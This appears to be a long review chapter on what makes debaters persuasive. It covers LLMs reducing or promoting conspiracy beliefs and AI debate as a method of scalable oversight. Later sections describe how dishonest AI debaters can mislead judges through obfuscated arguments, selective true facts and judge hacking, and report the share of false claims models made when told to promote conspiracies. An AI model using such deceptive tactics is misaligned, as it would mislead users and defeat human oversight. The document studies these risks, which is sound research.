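In *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2016) analysed transcripts of 108 of these debates to find what the winners do differently. Each debate begins with prepared speeches, followed by about half an hour of open discussion. The researchers identified the 20 words most typical of each side's opening speeches, then counted how often speakers in the discussion used their own side's words and how often they used their opponents'. They also tracked new words that one side introduced during the discussion and the other side then used.

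Winners responded to more of the points their opponents raised during the discussion, usually by attacking them. In a debate on whether millennials "don't stand a chance", for example, one side said young people had an advantage as "digital natives". The winning side replied that people from the previous generation had founded the companies that made them digital natives. Winners may also have spent less time repeating their prepared points, though this difference was not quite statistically significant.

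So audiences seem to reward speakers who engage with the other side, as the New York sixth-graders learned to do by arguing with adults. But using only these patterns, a computer could name the winner only 63% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 60% for counting applause and laughter. Speakers can also engage with a claim without refuting it. The reply about digital natives shows that millennials are not the first generation to understand computers, but not that they lack an advantage.

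Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017), in *Winning on the Merits*, tried to separate what speakers said from how they said it. They split each of 118 debates into about 14 topics. In a debate on the death penalty, one topic was the execution of innocent people, which tends to help abolitionists however they phrase it. They then trained a model to predict winners from style, such as the use of questions, numbers and emotional words, and from an estimate of whether each topic was strong or weak for each side.

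The full model predicted 73.7% of the winners, while a model using only style predicted 66.1%. The difference is only nine debates, and it may overstate the importance of content, because part of it might come from better use of style. The full model's input did not include which topics were strong, so for a debate it had not seen, the model had to infer this from the speakers' style.

A check with human readers is more convincing. Wang and colleagues asked three people to rate the topics in 20 debates without telling them who had won. The readers judged 44.4% of the topics that made sense to them to be strong for the eventual winners and 30.1% to be strong for the losers. This suggests that the winners had more persuasive material. However, agreement between the readers was low, at 0.32 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

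Winners were also more likely to steer the discussion towards topics that were strong for their side. By the model's estimate, 61% of their changes of subject did this, compared with 54% of the losers'. The vote doesn't distinguish between speakers who do this honestly, by concentrating on what matters most, and those who do it dishonestly, by dodging a good objection.

Even the human ratings measure how persuasive an argument is, not whether it is right. In a debate on admitting 100,000 Syrian refugees to the United States, one side said eight in ten of the Syrians it had resettled found work within six months. The other said resettling a family in America cost about 13 times as much as doing so closer to home. The model rated the topic as strong for both sides. Both figures could be true, and finding one more striking would not necessarily give an audience a better view of the policy. Neither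 study checked the speakers' claims or had a correct answer to compare the vote with.

### Project Debater against a champion

In February 2019, a debate in San Francisco matched a knowledgeable AI system against a person skilled at arguing. The system, Project Debater, which IBM had been developing since 2012, argued that governments should subsidise preschool. Its opponent, Harish Natarajan, had been a finalist at the world championships and had won the European title. Both had 15 minutes to prepare.

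The machine's strength was information. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) describes how the machine searched about 400 million newspaper articles for relevant claims and evidence, combined them with general arguments that people had written in advance, and arranged the results into speeches. It also tried to predict its opponent's arguments so that it could match a reply to the ones it heard.

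Natarajan was better at replying. CNN (2019) reported that he answered specific points, objecting, for instance, that governments can't fund every worthwhile programme. The machine cited several studies, but its rebuttal sounded more like a continuation of its opening speech. Its best counterarguments came at the end.

Natarajan won because audience support for subsidies fell from 79% to 62%, while opposition rose from 13% to 30%. But more than half the audience said the machine had added more to their knowledge, and about 20% said Natarajan had, according to VentureBeat (2019). Synced (2019) put the machine's share at almost 60%.

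The vote is a poor basis for concluding that the audience learned from one speaker and believed the other. Slonim and colleagues note that the machine could win over at most the 21% of the audience who didn't already agree with it, whereas Natarajan could win over 87%. If each speaker had converted about 26% of the other's supporters, the machine would have lost about 20 percentage points and gained about three, for a net loss of 17, which matches the actual result. One can't tell from the published totals whether this happened or whether Natarajan did all the persuading.

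The answers about knowledge have problems too. Nobody tested what the audience had learned, and people may feel better informed after hearing a lot of statistics, even if they don't understand or remember them. According to Fortune (2019), the spectators included hundreds of journalists, software engineers and people from the technology industry, at a conference run by IBM. They may have been unusually impressed by a talking computer.

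One event also can't show how such contests usually go. Scientific American's *An IBM AI Debates Humans* reports that in 2018 the machine won one debate and almost tied another. Slonim and colleagues later asked readers to rate opening speeches on 78 motions without telling them who or what had produced each speech. The machine's speeches scored close to those of expert human debaters, but significantly lower. Its worst mistakes came from missing the point, such as when it discussed livestock while arguing for more artificial insemination.

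In *The Limits of Political Debate* (The New Yorker, 2021), Benjamin Wallace-Wells writes that he first thought Natarajan had won by making the audience question the machine's way of looking at the issue. The San Francisco audience voted after hearing the debate once. When Wallace-Wells watched it a second and third time, he noticed that Natarajan had never really rebutted the machine's main argument, that preschool subsidies would pay for themselves and make society safer and more prosperous.

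## Experiments with AI as the more knowledgeable partner

A chatbot built on a large language model can argue about almost any subject and draw on more information than nearly anyone it talks to. Researchers can also control it in ways they can't control a human expert, by telling it which side to take and having it argue with thousands of people. Most experiments with chatbots measure whether people change their minds, but a few test whether people argue or reason better afterwards.

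### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. Participants rated their belief from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). About 60% of them then discussed the theory with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had told to argue against it. The model received each person's account of the evidence, so it could address their specific reasons. The control group talked to the same model about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Each conversation had three rounds and took about eight minutes on average.

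In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, and in the second it fell by 12.3 points more. After the conversations in the first experiment, 27% of the treatment group rated their theory below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Most people therefore kept their theory but held it less confidently. Belief had not significantly rebounded when the researchers contacted them again after ten days and after two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

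These figures come from the original paper, which has since needed correcting. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the public dataset contained stray rows from a coding error, and that the paper and the analysis applied different screening rules. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses, down from 2,190. They still put the reduction in belief at about 20%. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the results in two independent experiments, which is more reassuring than a reanalysis of the same data.

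### Why the conversations worked

*Just the facts*, by the same three researchers, tested eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 people to find out what made it work. The model still reduced belief when participants knew it was trying to change their minds, when it kept its answers short, and when the researchers asked participants to debate it. It failed only when the researchers told it to persuade people without giving any counterevidence. The information clearly mattered more than the format, but if the groups were equal in size, each had about 160 people, too few to rule out a modest advantage or disadvantage for debating.

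Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, found a similar result with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. Conversations tailored to participants' values reduced those beliefs, but not significantly more than conversations focused on information.

People might also find it easier to back down in front of a machine, as Halpern suggested when discussing students who argued with disguised adults. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* by having 955 participants talk to GPT-4o and telling some that it was an AI and others that it was an expert. The label made no significant difference, even though at least 45% of the expert group believed their partner was human.

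People may object to an AI partner more because it seems to be on the other political side than because it is trying to persuade them. In *Just the facts*, people changed their minds even when they knew the model was trying to persuade them. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, the stronger of two treatments lowered participants' ratings of how persuasive the model had been by about 0.3 standard deviations.

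*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested whether talking with a model reduces belief more than reading the facts alone. In the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, some participants discussed their suspicions with a model, some read a list of the known facts, and some had an unrelated conversation. Belief in the participant's own theory fell by about six points more after the discussion than after the list.

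Almost nobody knew anything about the Trump gunman's motives at that point, so the model had few facts to offer. It spent less time on evidence than it did in conversations about older conspiracy theories, and more time asking questions and explaining why people should be cautious when so little is known. The effect was about seven points compared with the unrelated conversation, roughly half the size of the effects in the 2024 experiments. Pointing out that the other person doesn't know the answer can evidently help a little, even when the partner doesn't know it either.

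### When the model argues for the conspiracy

In all the experiments described so far, the researchers told the model to argue for the position best supported by the evidence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues instead randomly assigned the model to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false. The four experiments included 3,996 Americans.

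| Model | Change in belief when it argued against the theory | Change when it argued for the theory | Share of its claims for the theory that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | −12.1 points | +13.6 | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | −11.0 | +4.6 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 | 89% |
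| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 | 82% |

The first two versions of GPT-4o were each about as good at misleading people as at correcting them. Participants in the first experiment started with an average belief of 55. If someone with that belief was considering a false theory, an average conversation against it would improve their Brier score from 0.30 to 0.18, while an average conversation for it would worsen their score to 0.47. The model had the same knowledge in both cases, so the side it argued determined whether the person became more accurate.

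In the first experiment, participants rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as slightly stronger than those against, and said they had learned more new information from them, so their impressions didn't help them tell which side was right. A policy of epistemic learned helplessness would have protected them, but it would also have stopped the model from correcting anyone.

Telling the model to use only accurate claims cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds and left its ability to argue against them almost unchanged. Part of the drop occurred because the model didn't promote the theory in 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often argued against it instead. When it did comply, it still increased belief, mostly by selecting true facts that looked suspicious or leaving out their context. So checking each of an opponent's statements is useful,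 but a person can confirm that every one is true and still reach a false conclusion.

When the researchers told four models to promote conspiracy theories, three mostly complied, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theories, and belief in them fell by 14 points. A developer can therefore build a model that resists this kind of instruction.

The damage was also reversible, at least in the short run. In the first experiment, a second conversation correcting the model's false claims lowered belief by 19 points, to below its starting level. Participants were also more careful about what they would say in public. Arguments against a theory reduced the share who said they would post in support of it by 24 percentage points, while no model increased that share by more than nine points.

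### More claims, but not always true ones

Political questions often have no correct answer, but researchers can still check the claims that change people's opinions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models argue with 76,977 people in Britain about 707 political issues. They told each model to use one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, or providing plenty of facts and evidence.

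Instructing the model to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Across the strategies, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

However, the instruction to provide facts made some models less accurate. Under that instruction, 62% of claims by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues also generated several replies at each turn and used the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. With open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

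The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce a lot of claims may run out of good ones. More persuasive models also aren't always less accurate. Among models that the researchers had trained in the same way for conversation, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

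*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), by Salvi and colleagues, compared GPT-4 with human opponents in debates involving 820 people. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent would end up agreeing with it more were 82% higher than in debates between people. A 50% chance of this happening against a human would become almost 65% against GPT-4. The margin of error is wide (26% to 161% higher odds), and without the personal information GPT-4 had no significant advantage.

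Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that tailoring arguments to a person is powerful. Hackenburg and colleagues, with almost a hundred times as many participants, found that tailoring added only about 0.4 points, and never more than one. The two experiments measured the effect differently, but the larger one gives a more precise estimate and included several ways of tailoring.

### AI against champion debaters

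Project Debater lost to a champion in 2019, but newer models are more persuasive than elite debaters, at least in writing. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the political issues by vote, did about eight hours of paid research and could win cash prizes. They shifted their partners' opinions by 8.3 points. The AI's effect was 4.6 points larger, and no individual debater's estimated effect was higher than the AI's average.

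The AI seems to have won by giving people more information. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and writing speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had come back for further training.

This is a problem for people who judge an opponent by how much they feel they have learned. In these conversations, inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with a feeling of having learned a lot as accurate ones were. People whose partner made more false claims were also hardly any more likely to suspect the partner of lying. A friendly manner may make this worse. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that people trusted a chatbot more when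 it was more conversational, even when it was badly wrong. Tools for checking its answers made them more sceptical.

The changes of opinion mostly faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the 2025 political experiments, about 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the conspiracy experiments, by contrast, the change seemed undiminished after two months. This may be because people soon hear the other side of a policy argument again but seldom hear anyone defend their particular conspiracy theory.

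### Practising against an AI

The 2026 experiment also tested whether debaters improve by practising against an opponent that has beaten them. Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could argue with the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. They had an average of about five practice conversations with the AI, then argued about the same issues with new people.

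The debaters wrote 19% longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. But their effect on opinions rose by only 1.0 point, and the margin of error (−0.5 to 2.5) includes zero. Like the sixth-graders who argued with adults, they picked up what their stronger opponent did most, which was to make a lot of claims.

This experiment was a hard test of the advice to seek stronger opponents, because the debaters already had nine years' experience on average and practised with the AI for only eight hours. No comparison group practised for the same time without the AI, so even a clear gain might have come from practice of any kind. The experiment also measured how well the debaters persuaded others, not whether they had become better at working out what was true.

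Beginners may have more to gain, and researchers have run several small trials with students. *Socratic AI in K–12 Science Classrooms* tested tenth-graders in science lessons. *AI-Supported Socratic Dialogue Agents vs. Generic AI Chatbots* (Namaziandost and Feng Teng, 2026) studied Iranian men learning English. Socratic agents are chatbots that teach mainly by asking questions. *Enhance College Students' Argumentation Skills and Critical Thinking through ChatGPT-assisted In-class Debates* studied Chinese students.

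| Trial | Groups compared | Assignment | Where the AI group gained more | No significant advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth-graders (90) | Lessons based on argument, with ChatGPT's Study Mode; the same kind of lessons without AI; control | Random | Scientific argument, critical thinking, confidence, engagement | Managing their own learning |
| English learners (90) | Socratic agent; ordinary chatbot; no AI | Random | Argument, critical thinking, beliefs about knowledge (Socratic agent only) | None reported |
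| College students (60) | Class debates with ChatGPT; ordinary class debates; regular lessons | Quasi-experimental | More and better counterarguments in essays, better reasons | Critical thinking |

The trials' abstracts report which differences were significant, but not their size. With about 30 students in each group, a simple comparison becomes significant only if the groups differ by about half a standard deviation, though adjusting for earlier scores lowers that threshold somewhat. Small trials therefore tend to miss modest effects and exaggerate the ones they detect. With groups of about 20, the study of class debates could easily have missed a real improvement in critical thinking.

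The trial with English learners is the most useful for separating a partner's knowledge from the way it argues. Students learned more from a Socratic chatbot that questioned them than from an ordinary one, which presumably had as much information. Halpern's adults, who kept asking students how they knew things, also helped more than classmates did. If the chatbot result holds up in a larger trial, it would suggest that students gain more when a knowledgeable partner makes them do some of the work.

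ChatGPT might also improve a student's essay without improving the student's reasoning. A student who can ask it for objections will include more of them. Only a test taken without AI can show that the student has learned to think of objections, and the abstract of the class-debate study doesn't say whether the final essays were written without it. The champion debaters did have to argue for themselves after practising, and they showed no clear gain.

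Huang (2026), in *AI as a debate coach*, followed 48 language learners who first prepared for debates with an instructor and then refined their arguments with chatbots. Their confidence in debating rose after each phase, including the one without AI, so some of the second increase may just reflect more practice. Huang relied on questionnaires, written reflections and interviews, which can't show whether the students debated any better. The students thought the chatbots were most useful for polishing speeches and finding evidence, and least useful for practising delivery.

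In most of these trials, the AI acted more like a tutor or assistant than an opponent, so the trials are better evidence for learning with a knowledgeable partner than for trying to beat one.

### From one corrected belief to the next

Someone who stops believing that the moon landing was a hoax has become more accurate about the moon landing. If the conversation with the model also improved their reasoning, they should become more accurate about claims they didn't discuss.

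In the first of the 2024 experiments, participants who had argued with the model about their own conspiracy theory also lowered their belief in 15 others by about 3 points, and most of that decrease remained two months later. But all 15 theories were false, so a person could improve on this measure by becoming more skeptical of every conspiracy theory, including the true ones. In the experiments where the model *promoted* conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues found that belief in other theories went up. Better reasoning wouldn't explain that increase, but a general change in how plausible conspiracies seem would explain both results.

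In the 2024 experiments, 1.2% of participants named a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret research into mind control. The model didn't significantly reduce their belief, which is what one would hope. But with so few people, the margin of error ran from a 39-point fall in belief to a 52-point rise, so Costello and colleagues could learn little about whether participants had become better at telling true conspiracies from false ones.

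In *Just the facts*, participants changed their minds more if they scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, which is a willingness to look for and consider evidence against one's own view. The model may have given evidence to people who were already in the habit of considering it, without teaching that habit to anyone who lacked it.

The follow-ups to the Trump and Kirk experiments come closest to testing transfer, because they asked about events that happened after participants talked to the model. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police charged another man with trying to kill him. Participants who had discussed the first attempt with the model had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the second would stay hidden from most people, compared with the other groups. The researchers had not preregistered that study's analyses, which makes a chance result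 more likely.

They did register the follow-up to the Kirk experiment, and 872 participants returned to answer questions about an attack on a Latter-day Saints church in Michigan that happened two and a half weeks after Kirk's death. Those who had discussed Kirk's death with the model were slightly less inclined to believe in conspiracies in general, a difference that was barely significant (p = .044). But they were about as suspicious of the official account of the church attack as the other participants, differing by half a point on a 100-point scale.

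## Experiments in which weaker judges hear stronger AI debaters

In the conspiracy experiments, a capable chatbot argued unopposed, and people's beliefs moved toward whichever side it took. AI debate adds an equally capable opponent so that the judge has to settle only one small dispute instead of the whole question, as in the choice between Alaska and Bali.

Irving and colleagues compare debate between AIs to the board game Go. A beginner can't tell whether a move by a world-class program is good, but can let two copies of the program play to the end and count the score.

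### How a debate narrows to one step

One of their examples involves counting prime numbers. In a small version, with moves invented for illustration, the question is how many primes there are from 1 to 64. The answer is 18, but a dishonest debater says 19. The judge can add and check whether a single number is prime, but has no time to check all 64. So the dishonest debater has to say how many primes are in each half of the range, and the opponent picks a half where the count is wrong. They repeat this until only one number is left, which the judge can check.

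| Range in dispute | Dishonest debater's counts for the two halves | True counts | Half the opponent picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 11 and 8 | 11 and 7 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 3 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 49–56 |
| 49–56 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 49–52 |
| 49–52 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 51–52 |
| 51–52 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 51 |

The dishonest debater ends up claiming that 51 is prime. The judge divides it by 3, gets 17, and rules for the opponent. The two counts in each row must add up to the number the debater has already given, so if that total is false, the count for at least one half is false too. Because each round halves the range, a dispute about the first billion numbers would take about 30 rounds.

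### What the theory assumes

Irving and colleagues analyzed debate using computational complexity theory. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Computer scientists generally consider such algorithms feasible. If a single system offers an answer with supporting evidence, the judge can settle questions whose answers are easy to check, such as whether someone has filled in a sudoku correctly. With two debaters and a polynomial number of turns, a suitable judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These problems include perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

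The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake. It shows that a suitable judge exists for each problem, but not that a person would be one. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. They worry that people may judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. A dishonest debater could then win by telling judges what they want to hear.

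In their first experiment, the judge was a neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from six visible pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. Two debaters then saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest debater won on 88.9% of the images, where winning meant beating all nine possible lies. This fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance.

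The debaters could choose which pixels to show but couldn't fake them, whereas a debater using ordinary language can make up a fact.

### Flaws that neither side can find

The prime-counting debate works only because the opponent knows the true count for every range. An opponent who knew that 19 was wrong, but not where the mistake was, would have to guess which half contained it in each round. They would reach the false claim about 51 in only one debate out of 64, and in the other 63 they would challenge a true count and lose.

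In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe debates about physics problems with human debaters and judges. At first, dishonest debaters got away with evasions and ambiguous wording, so the researchers designed rules to prevent this. One rule for AI debates lets a debater question a saved copy of its opponent, which doesn't know how the argument has developed since. But they found no rule to stop debaters from deliberately using what they call obfuscated arguments, long arguments for a false conclusion in which both debaters know there must be a mistake but neither knows where it is.

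Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored. The honest debater shows that it isn't prime, using a mathematical test that doesn't require finding any factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it (up to the square root, which is as far as anyone needs to look). One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without finding a factor. The dishonest debater can then claim that the honest proof must also contain a mistake, without saying where.

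Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work, since the honest debater could explain that finding factors is far harder than checking the proof. They were more worried about their physics debates, where the honest and dishonest arguments looked alike. To build an obfuscated argument, a dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if their answer were right, and that has about a 50% chance of being true even if their answer is wrong. They defend that claim with another chosen the same way, and so on. Eventually they are either defending a true claim or have made enough false assumptions to prove almost anything.

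A judge can't reject every argument that might contain a hidden mistake, because that would also reject honest arguments, which can be just as long. If one step in a thousand is wrong, a judge who checks one step at random has a 0.1% chance of finding the mistake, and otherwise sees a correct step, as in an honest argument.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument only if it is small enough for the debaters to find any flaw, or robust enough to hold despite a few flaws. Much of what experts know can't be put into such arguments. For example, an economist's long experience may justify 90% confidence in a forecast, even if the economist can't write a justification that a student could check line by line.

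### Replies to the objection

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that the honest side can always win with a feasible amount of computing, even against a liar with vastly more. However, the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that such an argument can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when a version that another AI could follow is short.

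*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead changes what the opponent has to do. Suppose an AI system, the prover, has written a long program and claims that it works. The prover splits this claim into smaller ones. The opponent, called the estimator, only has to give each smaller claim a probability of being true, and doesn't have to find a bug. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities, say whether it is too high or too low, and debate that claim. If neither side can find a flaw, the estimator wins.

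In the RSA example, the estimator could give each of the dishonest debater's two claims a 50% chance. To show that either figure was too low, the dishonest debater would have to know which range contained no factors, which nobody knows. The proof shows that the estimator needs only about as much computing power as the prover.

The protocol also rejects correct arguments that aren't stable. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its supporting claims have little effect on the conclusion. A programmer could meet this requirement by running many overlapping tests, so that doubts about any one of them matter little. A correct argument that depends on every step being exactly right loses, because the protocol can't distinguish it from an obfuscated one. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem that came from how the first version defined stability.

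*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The first debater again splits a claim into smaller ones. The opponent can either dispute one of them or object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. If the objection is right, the first debater loses.

Suppose the judge will accept a statistical assumption if most of the 99 published papers on a subject support it. The first debater says that 66 of them do. If the assumption lacks a majority, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the 66 don't. An opponent who checks one of the 66 at random has about a one in four chance of exposing the lie, and one who makes 16 random checks has about a 99% chance. But if the first debater claims a bare majority of 50, a single false entry could change the result, and the opponent might have to check all 50. The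 opponent can then object that the argument is too sensitive to a single error.

Debate saves more work when each supporting claim depends on further claims. If each claim rests on 99 others, three levels deep, the lowest level has almost a million claims. If the chance of picking a false claim is at least a quarter at each level, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing the lie, so about 290 debates would expose it 99% of the time.

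The 2026 protocol also gives a stronger guarantee, because honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. The 2025 protocol works on average over many questions, and the estimator's winning strategy may depend on what the prover does. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box, using people's verdicts without any information about how they reach them. So the replies make good use of robust arguments but do not make fragile ones reliable, and Barnes and Christiano had already said judges couldn't trust fragile arguments.

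### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

Most experiments test a looser form of debate than these protocols describe, in which the judge reads the whole debate and picks a winner instead of ruling on one final step.

The first results came in 2022, when Alicia Parrish and colleagues tried debates of one or two turns on difficult reading-comprehension questions. These short debates didn't make judges more accurate, according to Carro and colleagues.

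*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported a better result from longer debates. The debaters could read a science-fiction story that the judge couldn't see. One defended the right answer to a question about the story and the other defended a wrong one, and both could show the judge short quotations that software had checked. The judge decided when to end the debate. The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges, and 12 were on New York University's debate team.

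For comparison, the researchers used consultancy, in which one adviser argues for one answer without an opponent. The adviser had a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% of the time after consultancies, a difference that was just significant (p = .04). Debates were also about a third shorter. The researchers added consultancy several months after the debates had begun, so the judges' experience may have affected the comparison. The result held when they partly controlled for such differences.

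Judges also reported their confidence, under a scoring rule that penalized confident mistakes and deducted a little for each extra round. After consultancies with human advisers, their average score was worse than if they had given each answer 50% at the start and stopped there, while after human debates it was better than that baseline.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested the idea again in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using AI debaters and both human and AI judges.

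| Debaters or advisers | Judges | Without help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The human judges in the 2024 study did no better when they could ask the debaters questions. When the judges were wrong, it was usually because the honest debater had argued badly, often by choosing poor quotations.

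These results depend on the checked quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which their answer was correct. Consultancy is also a weak comparison because the adviser is wrong half the time by design, and somebody who consults a real economist would expect them to be right more often.

### What happens as debaters and consultants improve

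Making debaters more persuasive helps the liar as well as the honest debater, so the judge won't necessarily benefit. Khan and colleagues tested this with 20 debaters of varying skill, built from four models. To make a model more persuasive, they had it write up to 16 versions of each argument and used the one that another model predicted the judge would like best. That second model wasn't given the correct answer.

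Every model had a higher Elo rating when it argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive models. Judges became more accurate as the debaters improved. With consultants, however, the same selection improved the dishonest ones more than the honest ones, and judges became less accurate.

Michael and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they compared GPT-4 with the more skilful human debaters. Judges' accuracy was six points higher with humans than with GPT-4 in debate and six points lower in consultancy, though chance could explain either difference. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. When it did so alone, judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it defended the right answer. Human advisers who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

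The judges' mistakes suggest why skill has opposite effects in debate and consultancy. In 46% of the mistaken verdicts after human debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence that a more skilled debater would have used. In 52% of the mistaken verdicts after consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser, and this would be even harder with a more skilled one.

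AI advisers may make this worse, because *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that being right helped AI persuaders less than it helped human ones. A person facing a skilled advocate might therefore do better to find an equally skilled one for the other side and listen to both than to debate the first alone.

Choosing the most persuasive of 16 arguments is a mild form of competition. Models trained to win over thousands of debates have more opportunity to win by exploiting the judge's errors, which is called judge hacking.

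### Debates without a hidden text

As Jiang and colleagues objected, debate might have helped in these experiments only because the debaters showed the judge parts of a hidden story.

In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues extended the experiments to mathematics, programming and logic, with weaker AI models as judges. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these tasks. Carro and colleagues add that when the debaters had no information hidden from the judge, debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge to answer alone. It could reduce accuracy when the judge was the same model as the debaters or much weaker.

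### People judging unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues collected 507 human judgments across five experiments in 2026, without hiding any text from the judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated ten subjects that few people know much about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules). Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. About half the participants started with a false general belief about the subject, for instance that supersonic airliners never existed.

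Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, a statistically significant increase (p = .028). With consultancy, their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain, though they became more confident.

This is encouraging but weaker than it looks. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so replacing their first answers with guesses would have produced about half of the rise. The percentages imply about 90 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, so chance could explain the nine-point difference in their final accuracy. The evidence that accuracy rose after debate is stronger than the evidence that debate beats consultancy.

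The smaller rise on a related question that the debaters hadn't discussed was not statistically significant, and the margin of error for final accuracy ran from 49% to 67%. Carro and colleagues argue that the benefit carried over, partly on the grounds that they found no significant difference between this group and the main debate group. But with so few people, they could have missed a difference of 13 points or more in either direction.

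Even a clear result would have shown only a limited kind of transfer. For example, someone who learns from a debate about American policy that supersonic airliners existed can use that fact to answer a question about a crash in 2000 without getting any better at judging arguments.

Combining several people's verdicts seemed to help more. When the researchers weighted each person's vote by their confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the participants discuss the debate before giving a final answer did not improve accuracy further.

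### AI models as judges

The results for AI judges were mixed. Of the five commercial models that judged without instructions about what to believe, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Three small open models all got worse, and one of them, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

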